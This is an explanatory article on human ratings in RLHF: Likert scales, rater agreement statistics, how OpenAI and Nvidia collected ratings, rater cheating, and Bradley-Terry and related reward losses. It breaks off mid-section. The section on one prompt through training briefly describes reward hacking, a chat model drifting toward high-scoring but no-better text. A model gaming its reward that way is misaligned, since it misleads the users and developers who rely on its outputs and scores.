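# Human ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback: 1-to-5 scores, their problems, and checklists

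## What human ratings are for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgments of its responses. After its first round of training, a language model can only continue text. If a user types a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions. Developers use RLHF, along with other methods, to turn such a model into a chat assistant, and it became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People judge how good responses are, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward in the chat model's further training.

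Human judgment matters most where no program can check the answer. An explanation or a poem can be better or worse, but it isn't simply right or wrong like the solution to an equation. Judging an answer is also easier than writing one. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert points out that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

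### One prompt through training

Suppose the prompt is "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk? Answer in one sentence." By this stage developers have already trained the model on example answers, so it responds to questions instead of merely continuing them. It picks its words partly at random, so it can write several different responses to the same prompt:

- Response A: "Boil it for six minutes, then cool it under the tap."
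- Response B: "Boil it for ten minutes."
- Response C: "That depends on the egg. Try a few times and see what you like."

People then judge the responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of this process that later work treats as standard. Ouyang and colleagues used this version to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

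The rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, were used to train a reward model. This is a language model with its last layer changed so that it takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model until the response people preferred tends to get the higher number, using a loss function based on the difference between the two scores. If most labelers ranked response A first, the reward model should learn to score A above B and C, and to give high scores to similar answers to other cooking questions. It can then rate responses that no person has read, and far more of them than a team of contractors could.

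In the last stage, the chat model answers new prompts that have no human labels (about 31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each response, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model only roughly approximates human judgment, a chat model optimized hard enough against it drifts toward text that scores high without being any better, which researchers call reward hacking. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the model's word choices move away from those it made at the start of this stage, so a response that departs further needs a higher score to offset it.

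The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as a continuing process in which production teams keep updating the preference data, the reward model and the test prompts. RLHF is also no longer the only step in a chat model's later training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it between training a model to imitate example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can verify the result. Language models now supply many of the preference judgments. Lambert writes that academic studies find this synthetic data performs about as well as human data, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

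### Comparing finished models

The other use of ratings is to find out which finished model is better. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers compare responses from the largest InstructGPT with responses from GPT-3, a model of the same size without the extra training. The labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The researchers used these judgments only to evaluate the models, not to train them.

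*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a more recent example from the company Sovrano AI, collected 413 questions that 47 business experts wrote from their own working experience, such as how to handle the works-council step in a German personnel decision. Six models answered the questions, and two experts scored each response from 1 to 5 on five attributes, checked it against a list of five to ten requirements specific to the question, and ranked it against the other responses. A model "solved" a question if its response averaged at least 3.0 and met at least 60% of the requirements. Anthropic's Fable 5 came first, solving 56.9% of the questions.

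Comparing models tolerates more rating error than training does. In a comparison, one grader's odd verdict matters little because it is averaged with hundreds of others. Arnal and colleagues drew repeated samples from their own questions and found that about 100 questions were typically enough to separate each model from its neighbor in the ranking at the 1% significance level, although individual experts often disagreed. Averaging doesn't remove errors that graders share, such as an undue preference for long answers. These shared errors do more harm in training, because the reward model learns them and then rewards the chat model for them.

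### The forms a judgment can take

A rater can judge the egg responses in at least five ways.

| Form | Responses shown | Rater's task | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating | A | Score the response from 1 to 5 | 4 |
| Pairwise comparison | A and B | Pick the better response | A |
| Ranking | A, B and C | Put the responses in order | A, B, C |
| Preference strength | A and B | Say which is better and by how much | A is much better |
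| Checklist | A | Does it give a time? Is the time right for a soft yolk? Is it one sentence? Does it say whether to start from cold or boiling water? | Yes, yes, yes, no: 3 out of 4 |

Each form keeps some information and loses some. The comparison records that A is better than B but not whether A is good, since both responses could be poor. The absolute rating records how good a response is, provided that different people mean the same thing by a 4. A reader who sees only the 4 cannot tell why the response missed the last point, whereas the checklist shows that the reason was the starting temperature of the water. However, a response gets no credit on the checklist for anything the checklist's writer left out, such as the useful advice to cool the egg.

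Scales for preference strength differ in whether they allow a tie. Lambert's lecture shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie, which makes the rater favor one response. Anthropic used the eight-point scale for early Claude models.

Developers can also convert one form into another. They can split a ranking into pairs, or compare two responses by their absolute ratings whenever the scores differ. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs and keeps 1-to-5 ratings as extra information. Absolute scores still enter training when developers convert them into pairs. UltraFeedback, an influential dataset from 2023, pairs high-rated responses with low-rated ones, so any fault in the ratings carries over to the pairs.

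### Where the Likert scale comes from

Papers on language models usually call a 1-to-5 or 1-to-7 rating a "Likert scale". The scale that the American social psychologist Rensis Likert introduced in 1932 to measure attitudes was a sum of several ratings. A respondent read a series of statements on one subject and marked each on a range such as "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove". The researcher then turned the marks into numbers and added them up.

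Researchers add up the answers to many statements because each answer reflects the statement's wording and the respondent's mood or inattention as well as the attitude in question. Over many statements, these other influences partly cancel out. In *Likert Scales*, a guide for researchers, Ferrando, Morales-Vives and colleagues (2025) stress that neither a single item from a Likert scale nor its row of answer options is itself a Likert scale. They note that Likert himself regarded the answer format as secondary.

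But the format is the part people see and copy, which is probably how it got the name. By the 2010s, research on text generation almost always used the name for the format alone. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed 135 papers from the field's specialist conferences. They found 37 that used Likert scales, only one of which combined the items into a total, as Likert intended. They recommended dropping the name for single questions, but researchers kept using it that way. Ouyang and colleagues labelled a single 1-to-7 question about overall quality "Likert scale" and listed it next to eleven yes-or-no questions about matters such as invented facts and harmful advice. Lambert's lecture applies the term to graded comparisons between two responses.

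Likert's questionnaire measured the person who filled it in, whereas ratings in RLHF are meant to measure the response, so anything particular to the rater, including a habit of scoring high or low, is a source of error. When raters answer only one question, there are also no other items to offset the quirks of its wording. Arnal and colleagues average five attributes into one score, which in this respect is closer to Likert's idea than most scales that carry his name.

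### Ordinal and interval data

The numbers on a rating scale are ordered, so a 4 is better than a 3. Data that have only an order are called ordinal. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the winner may be a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up. Interval data also have equal steps, like degrees on a thermometer. The distance from 2 to 3 is the same as the distance from 4 to 5, which makes an average meaningful.

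In Ferrando and colleagues' model of rating, a person's impression can have any strength, and thresholds divide it into categories. A 1-to-5 scale has four thresholds. If they are evenly spaced, the scores behave much like interval data. If they crowd together at one end, the scores keep their order but the steps between them become unequal. For example, a rater who gives a 4 to anything acceptable and a 5 only to something exceptional has put a large gap between 4 and 5.

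Uneven steps between scores can reverse a comparison of averages. Suppose a rater gives one model scores of 4, 4 and 4, and another 5, 5 and 1. The averages are 4 and about 3.7, so the first model wins. Now suppose the rater sees the step from 4 to 5 as three times as large as each of the other steps, so that a 5 should count as a 7. The second model's average rises to 5 and it wins, though the rater's judgments are the same. The median depends only on the order of the scores, so it favors the second model in both cases.

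Researchers average the scores anyway. Of the 37 papers with Likert scales that Amidei and colleagues examined, 31 treated the scores as interval data, and only one of them gave a reason. Statisticians disagree about how much harm this does. Amidei and colleagues cite Geoffrey Norman, who found the usual tests fairly robust to ordinal data, and Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke, who gave examples of false positives and distorted effect sizes. Treating scores as interval data seldom matters when the gap between two models is large, but a small gap in average score deserves more suspicion.

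### Measuring agreement

If two people judge the same response differently, a reward model has no single target to learn. The simplest measure of consistency between raters is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, about as well as one labeler matches another.

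Raw agreement looks better than it is, because people who guess also agree now and then. Two people who flip coins to choose between A and B will match half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the raters agree as often as they would by chance, and negative values mean they agree less often than that. If chance agreement among the InstructGPT labelers was one half, their 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

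Cohen's kappa is for two raters and estimates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each answer. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups by pooling everyone's answers. In both, the estimate depends on how lopsided the answers are. If two raters check 100 responses for a stated cooking time, each say "yes" 90 times, and agree on 90 of the responses, chance alone would give 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.44. If each rater had split their answers evenly between yes and no, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. A checklist on which nearly every answer is "yes" can therefore have a low kappa even when the raters usually agree.

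The basic kappas also treat a 4 against a 5 as the same size of disagreement as a 1 against a 5. For this kind of reason, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reported the average distance between raters' scores instead of exact matches for its scored questions. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance and can also count larger gaps between scores as greater disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, even if some skipped items, and its values of 1 and 0 mean the same as kappa's.

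Raters can partly agree on which items are strong and still have a low alpha, because they give those items different scores. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), alpha for scores of business ideas was often close to zero and sometimes negative. But when the researchers compared the ideas that each evaluator had scored above their own median, these selections in many cases overlapped more than the scores would suggest.

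Kendall's tau measures how far two raters agree on the order of responses, ignoring the scores themselves. It is the number of pairs of responses they put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and 0 means no relation. If one rater ranks the egg responses A, B, C and another, who thinks a wrong time is worse than none, ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two of the three pairs, so tau is one third. In Arnal and colleagues' study, tau between experts was 0.34 for direct rankings, 0.35 for those derived from 1-to-5 scores and 0.43 for those derived from checklists. Without ties, 0.34 means that two experts put about 67% of pairs in the same order, and 0.43 means about 71%.

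Ties complicate the picture, and short scales produce many of them. A common variant, tau-b, adjusts for ties. *GenRubric* (2026) gives the formula, in which C is the number of pairs in the same order, D the number in opposite orders, and T₁ and T₂ the numbers of pairs tied by only one rater or only the other:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

Tau-b's adjustment for ties can make a coarse scale look better than it is. For example, five responses make ten pairs. If the trusted ranking has no ties, a fine scale that gets eight pairs right and two wrong has a tau-b of 0.60. A coarse scale that picks out the best response and ties the other four gets four pairs right and leaves six undecided, but its tau-b is 0.63. Without the adjustment, the score is the number of right pairs minus the number of wrong pairs, divided by all ten, which gives the fine scale 0.60 and the coarse scale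 0.40. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) warns of this effect in tests of language models as raters. On measures without the adjustment, two of the models it tested did best with a 0-to-100 scale, less well with a 1-to-5 scale and worst with a yes-or-no verdict.

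## How ratings are collected from people

To collect ratings, a developer has to find raters, test them, tell them what a good response is, and then decide which of their answers to keep. Developers publish little about this work, but three cases are well documented. OpenAI described its labeling for InstructGPT in 2022. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) released an open dataset of rated responses that the chip company Nvidia had collected, along with the guidelines its raters followed. The third case is Project Lily, a current OpenAI operation in which hundreds of contractors rate responses to real ChatGPT conversations. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from leaked guides, chat channels and rating tools described in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media.

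### Recruiting and testing raters

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists a good education and excellent English as the usual requirements for raters. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also tested candidates, because some of the prompts were about violence, politics or other delicate subjects. It found the candidates through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies labeled data. They flagged texts that were likely to provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several responses to the same prompt. The researchers had done the same tasks and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote their own answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement and an average score of 6.

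OpenAI also asked the candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. It wanted a team whose members together covered many groups, but the law didn't allow it to hire by demographic category. The question had no pass mark, so the researchers used their own judgment to make the final choice.

A test of this kind selects people who think like the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues accept this, and write that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the labelers'. The test may not have made the raters more consistent. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them, and kept their work out of the training data. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the tested group. The two groups may not have judged equally hard material, so this doesn't show that testing makes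 raters less consistent, but the figures give no sign that it helped.

Nineteen of the roughly 40 InstructGPT labelers answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Nvidia used about 1,000 raters, all living in the United States, whom it reached through Scale AI. They weren't programmers, so Nvidia filtered out prompts that contained code and told the raters to skip any that remained.

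OpenAI kept its team of labelers small so that researchers could talk to them directly, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Nvidia had 1,000 raters, so it could collect several opinions on every response. But any two of them had seldom rated the same responses, which makes it harder to tell whether one rater's scores are unusual.

### Instructions

Raters need to know which quality comes first when two conflict. The InstructGPT instructions asked for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when comparing models in the final evaluation. Labelers could therefore prefer a helpful response with a factual error during training data collection but rank it below a more accurate one in the final evaluation.

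Even the second rule had an exception for responses that were much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. Labelers were supposed to prefer such a response unless the subject was a high-stakes one, such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they had to imagine which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. OpenAI also dropped a question about whether a response was "potentially harmful", because labelers could only speculate about how someone would use the text. It replaced that question with narrower ones, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

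Nvidia's guidelines describe every score in words. A response gets 4 for helpfulness if it fully matches the spirit of the request, 2 if it helps in part but misses the user's overall goal in some way, and 0 if it is of no use. In one of the worked examples, the prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains any religious comments. The response "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets a 3, although both get full marks for correctness. A rater who hadn't seen the example might well have given both a 4. Nvidia still had to settle further cases with Scale AI as the work went on, including how to judge helpfulness when the prompt was unclear.

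Instructions to labelers can also affect how the finished model behaves. OpenAI told its labelers to reward responses that admitted uncertainty. When given a simple question, InstructGPT sometimes wrote that there was no single answer and listed several, even when one was clearly right. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction partly caused this.

According to the leaked Project Lily guides, a good response shows an understanding of what the user wants, gives accurate help, and is clear, natural and suitably warm. Patel (2026), in *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'*, adds that raters look for stock AI phrasing, condescension, emojis and flattery. They also mark down responses in which the chatbot pretends to have lived a human life, for example by mentioning what it likes to do "as a chef". However, Patel reports that raters on the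 project don't grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, which suggests that other teams check it. A fluent response with a subtle error could therefore score well in this project.

One anonymous reviewer told 404 Media that the rules keep changing and often contradict each other. This is a single account, but Ouyang and colleagues also say they revised their instructions throughout the project, sometimes because the old ones were confusing or inconsistent. Each revision makes earlier and later scores harder to compare, because the same response may get a different score under the new rules.

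### The screen and the order of questions

InstructGPT labelers first saw a prompt with one response at a time. They rated the response from 1 to 7, a scale with only its ends labeled (worst and best), and then answered a set of yes-or-no questions. After rating every response to the prompt, they ranked them all together on a second page. OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality but discarded the tied pairs before training the reward model.

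Nvidia's raters judged two responses to each prompt, down from four in an earlier dataset, HelpSteer, to make the work less tiring. They scored each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A high score for complexity or verbosity does not mean the response is better. Raters also ticked boxes for particular faults, such as missing information or a contradiction, answered a pass-or-fail question about safety, and said how confident they were.

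Raters then stated which of the two responses they preferred, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) published these preferences separately in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters chose one of six answers, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. They could avoid choosing only by declaring both responses invalid, which Nvidia reserved for very bad pairs. Nvidia left out the tie to make raters commit to a choice and look for small differences. It instructed raters who found none to prefer the shorter response, so the data contain a slight preference for brevity that comes from Nvidia and not from the raters.

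In Project Lily, the contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. A summary of the user's past ChatGPT requests sometimes appears above it. According to Cox, the contractor then summarizes what the user seems to want before rating and critiquing a set of responses. Secondary press accounts add that the contractor compares four responses, marks passages in them, explains the judgment and scores each response from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hard to improve). Le Fil IA's *OpenAI emploie des centaines de prestataires qui lisent vos conversations avec ChatGPT* (2026), a machine-written French summary, also gives the scale as one to seven. Summarizing the request first probably helps because it lets a reviewer see whether the rater has misread the request, which would lead the rater to misjudge every response.

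Both the InstructGPT and the HelpSteer2 raters scored responses one at a time before comparing them. This makes people read each response properly before they choose. It also means the comparison isn't independent of the scores, because someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data, preferences and differences in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90, and some of that may come from asking for both in one sitting.

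The order of the responses may also affect ratings. Nvidia's raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that people may favor what they read last. Randomizing the order for each rater would separate the two explanations.

### Written reasons

A score without an explanation is hard to audit. If a rater gives a 5 and a reviewer would have given a 3, the reviewer can't tell from the score whether the rater was careless or noticed something the reviewer had missed. Nvidia therefore asked raters to justify each preference in writing, and Project Lily asks for critiques.

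In one of Nvidia's examples, the prompt asked for a list of four items marked with lower-case letters, starting from d. One response used capital letters and got its facts about respiration wrong. The rater named both faults in the justification, so a reviewer can check each against the text. The preference alone ("much better") would have been the same if the rater had noticed only one.

Justifications also show where a form doesn't fit what raters think. In about 7.6% of the justifications in HelpSteer2, the rater never said which response was better. Some listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing the responses, and others called the responses equal, although the form had no such option. Those raters still had to choose one, and without their justifications the choice would look like a real, if slight, preference.

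### Repeat ratings and filtering

To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most of its InstructGPT comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues list this as a limitation, since more labels would have shown where people disagree. With a single label, researchers also can't tell an unusual opinion from an accidental click.

For HelpSteer2, at least three people scored each response. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people scored it. Each response had 3.41 raters on average. Nvidia then kept the three sets of scores that agreed best. Scale AI had at least two people review every annotation, and removed the work of raters whom it didn't trust or who regularly disagreed with the others. Nvidia dropped any prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either response still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Over the whole process,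 it threw out about half of all annotations. This left 10,681 prompts with two rated responses each.

Wang, Dong and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. A disagreement between scores of 0 and 4 therefore counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1.

| Attribute | At first | After clearer guidelines and quality control | After the last filter |
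|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Coherence has a low kappa, apparently in part because nearly every response was coherent. The average score was 3.64 out of 4, and kappa falls when scores cluster at one end of the scale.

The rise from left to right is probably partly due to raters learning to agree, but dropping disagreements also raises agreement automatically. Suppose five people score a response 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4. Keeping only the three closest scores removes both 1s, so the response looks good. That is the right result if the two low scorers were careless, but not if they were the only people who noticed a false claim. The middle column combines the effect of clearer guidelines with the effect of this selection, and the published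 figures don't separate them. The kappa of 0.79 therefore applies to the cleaned dataset and doesn't show how well another developer's raters would agree using the same guidelines.

Nvidia filtered the preferences even more strictly. It coded them from −3 to 3 and averaged the three closest answers for each pair. In the example that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues give, four raters answered −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three, −1, 2 and 3, are still 4 points apart, so Nvidia excluded the pair. It also excluded pairs whose average rounded to zero, 22% of the total, because a reward model would learn little from them. Agreement between raters (kappa) rose from 0.489 for the raw answers to 0.878, and 7,118 pairs were left, about two thirds of the prompts.

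Removing the close calls is a sensible way to make training data, because a reward model needs a clear target. Nvidia's own reward models did very well with such data. But a model trained on it learns mostly from cases where people found it easy to agree.

### Cheating

Filtering assumes that most raters are trying to do the job. A second report, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), covers raters who weren't. It draws on internal documents and interviews with anonymous contractors, and these two kinds of evidence deserve different amounts of trust.

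The documents show that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom check the others' work, including for signs of AI use. These reviewers may not use AI themselves, even to correct their grammar. They also may not use AI-detection software, which the document describes as unreliable. They have to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work, and they mustn't tell the contractor what made them suspicious, since that would make cheating easier to hide. Cox reports that the warning signs include repeated words, frequent dashes and finishing very quickly. Cheating is common enough that someone wrote a procedure for detecting it, but this evidence doesn't show how common it is.

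Two of the three OpenAI contractors Cox interviewed said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that had hired two of the three, said that its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches, but it gave no numbers.

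A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they tried to sabotage the training by either choosing responses at random or picking the worst one. They weren't sure it made any difference, given how many other people were rating. No document backs up this account.

Suppose honest raters agree on 80% of pairs. If one rater in ten chooses at random, average agreement falls to about 74%. If one in ten always picks the response they think is worse, it falls to about 69%. Nvidia's method would catch many raters who deliberately choose badly, because when one person gives a 0 and two others give 4s, two more people rate the response and the 0 is then likely to be dropped. The method is worse at catching lazy raters. On a scale from 0 to 4, someone who gives every response a 2 is never more than 2 points away from anyone else, so their scores alone never trigger an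 extra rating. Where only one person labels each pair, as with most of the InstructGPT data, there is no second answer to compare with.

Contractors who use AI are harder to catch by measuring agreement. A language model's ratings are usually plausible, and two contractors who consult the same model will tend to agree with each other. A check that removes outliers might even keep their ratings and discard those of an honest contractor who disagrees. This is presumably why OpenAI's reviewers look at the writing and the speed of the work. A contractor who lets a model pick the score but writes the explanation without it would show few signs of AI use in either.

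### Pay and time pressure

Poor pay and tight deadlines give raters a reason to work carelessly, but there is little good evidence on either. The Project Lily reviewer who complained about the rules called the work "very rote", and Patel puts the pay at more than $50 an hour. In OpenAI's 2022 survey, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that their pay was fair, and six found the work repetitive. The survey was anonymous, but OpenAI was also paying the raters, and about half the team didn't answer. For HelpSteer2, Scale AI set pay according to the project, the skills required and local living costs, but Wang, Dong and colleagues give no figure.

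The clearest numbers on workload come from a different kind of labeling, in which Kenyan employees of the company Sama read and labeled passages of text. Two workers said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some more than 1,000 words long, according to LADbible's account of another outlet's interviews. Sama said the target was 70, and that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax. A worker has about two minutes per passage at 250 a shift, and nearly eight at 70. Comparing several chatbot responses and writing down the reasons could easily take longer than either.

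## How ratings become a reward

An untrained reward model gives responses arbitrary numbers. To train it, developers choose a loss, a formula whose value is larger the worse the model's numbers fit the human ratings, and adjust the model to reduce the loss. The choice of loss also determines how much of the information in the ratings reaches the chat model. The loss can use the scores themselves, only which of two responses scored higher, or which scored higher and by how much.

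Suppose a partly trained reward model gives a reward of 1.2 to response A (cook the egg for six minutes, then cool it) and 0.4 to response B (cook it for ten minutes).

### Regression on scores

Regression trains the model to predict the human score directly. If r is the model's output and s is the score, the loss is

loss = (r − s)²

If a rater gave A a 4 and B a 2, the loss is 7.84 for A and 2.56 for B. The model already scores A above B, but the regression loss measures only how far each output is from its rating. Training therefore raises both outputs until they are close to 4 and 2. The same formula works for a score computed from a checklist.

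Nvidia's first regression models for HelpSteer2 produced five numbers, one for each attribute that raters scored, and used a weighted sum of them as the reward. ArmoRM, one of the reward models that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests, produces 19 numbers.

Squared error treats scores as interval data, so predicting a 3 for a response that got a 4 gives the same loss as predicting a 1 for a response that got a 2. Regression also assumes that a 4 means the same thing from every rater and for every prompt. When raters disagree, the prediction with the lowest loss is the average of their scores, so a response with scores of 1 and 5 has the same target as one with two 3s.

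A reward model trained on ratings learns how good a response is, not just whether it beats another one. Its scores stay close to the raters' scale, so a developer can read a 3.8 as "nearly perfect" or discard training examples that score below 3.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It gives every item a hidden strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. Reward models write the strength as e to the power of the reward, which gives

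P(A preferred to B) = e^r_A / (e^r_A + e^r_B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between the egg responses is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that A wins 69% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse)

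The loss is 0.371 if the rater preferred A and 1.171 if the rater preferred B. In the second case, training narrows or reverses the gap between the two responses' scores.

The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' rewards. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so the loss ignores the absolute level. A reward therefore means little unless it is compared with the reward of another response to the same prompt. Nvidia's best Bradley-Terry model gave the responses in one benchmark rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

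The model also assumes that each response has a single level of quality, which all raters perceive with some random error. If half the raters prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, the comparisons split evenly, and the model learns to score short and long answers as equally good.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, asked why this works with so few comparisons per response. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chat models, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, over 26,000 for each. In reward training, a response typically appears in just one comparison, too few to estimate a separate score for it. But a reward model computes its score from the text, so what it learns from one egg answer carries over to others. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions,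 the differences between the model's rewards approach the true differences as the data grow. Their error bound is loosest for pairs in which one response nearly always wins, because those comparisons reveal little about how much better that response is.

### Turning scores into pairs

To train on scores with the Bradley-Terry loss, a developer takes two responses to the same prompt and labels the one with the higher score "chosen" and the other "rejected". These labels don't record the size of the gap, so scores of 5 and 1 are treated the same as scores of 4 and 3.

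Turning scores into preference pairs removes the effect of a rater's habit of scoring high or low, but only when the same person scored both responses. A strict rater's 3 and 1 produce the same pair as a generous rater's 5 and 3. When different people scored the two responses, a generous rater may give the worse one a 4 while a strict rater gives the better one a 3, so the worse response is marked as preferred.

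In the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt on four attributes. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues describe one later way to convert these scores into a preference pair. It averages each response's four scores, takes the response with the highest average as chosen, and picks the rejected one at random from the other three, so it uses only one of the six possible pairs per prompt. The original *UltraFeedback* (2023) reward model also used the size of the difference between the scores, which again requires assuming that the steps between scores are equal.

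Two responses with equal scores can't form a preference pair. In HelpSteer2, the two responses to a prompt had the same helpfulness score in about 27% of cases, so simply converting scores into pairs discards more than a quarter of the prompts. However, raters who compared such responses directly often preferred one of them.

Developers also tend to drop ties from direct comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, and 30 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 call it a tie. Without the ties, A wins 75% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10. If each tie counts as half a win for each, A wins 60% of the time and the gap is 0.41. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) proves that ignoring ties can bias the measured strength of preferences in this way, even with unlimited data, and proposes a version of Bradley-Terry that gives ties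 their own probability.

Another option is to train the reward model toward a chosen probability, called a soft label. A tie gets a target of 0.5, so the loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) develops the theory for such graded answers and finds that including some ties helps the reward model learn, given the same number of training samples.

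### Margins and weights

The plain Bradley-Terry loss treats "much better" and "slightly better" alike. *Llama 2* (2023) changed this by subtracting a margin from the reward difference inside the sigmoid, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. Meta's raters compared more than a million pairs of responses and marked the preferred one as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. One version of the loss gave these ratings margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

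Nvidia's scaled Bradley-Terry loss instead puts the strength of the preference outside the sigmoid, as a weight from 1 to 3. A weight of 3 has the same effect as showing the model the pair three times.

| Loss | Formula | Loss for rewards of 1.2 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −log σ(r_better − r_worse) | 0.371 |
| With a margin of 1 | −log σ(r_better − r_worse − 1) | 0.798 |
| With a weight of 3 | −3 log σ(r_better − r_worse) | 1.113 |

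A margin sets how far apart the rewards should be, while a weight sets how much the pair matters. Suppose a rater called A much better (a strength of 3) and the model has the order right, but with a gap of only 1. The margin loss is 2.13, and the weighted loss is 0.94. If the order is wrong, with a gap of −3, the margin loss is 6.00 and the weighted loss is 9.15. Weighting therefore concentrates the penalty on reversed orders, whereas a margin also penalizes correct orders whose gap is too small. Wang and colleagues suspect that penalizing correct orders can push a model away from correct predictions. They also expect weighting to cope better with careless raters, because people make fewer mistakes when one response is much better.

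Both methods need someone to choose numbers. A margin of 3 for "much better" makes sense only if the rater's three steps are equal and each matches one unit of reward, and nothing in the ratings supports either assumption. A weight of 3 is just as arbitrary, but it doesn't fix the size of the reward gap.

Meta reported that the margin improved its helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs with a clear difference. Those pairs were easier anyway. On the helpfulness test set, the model picked the response people preferred in 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones, which is close to chance. A year later, Meta dropped the margin because the improvements diminished once there was more data (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

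### Ordinal models

An ordinal model gives each response a reward r and learns from the data where the thresholds between one score and the next lie. The probability of a score of k or lower is

P(score ≤ k) = σ(threshold_k − r)

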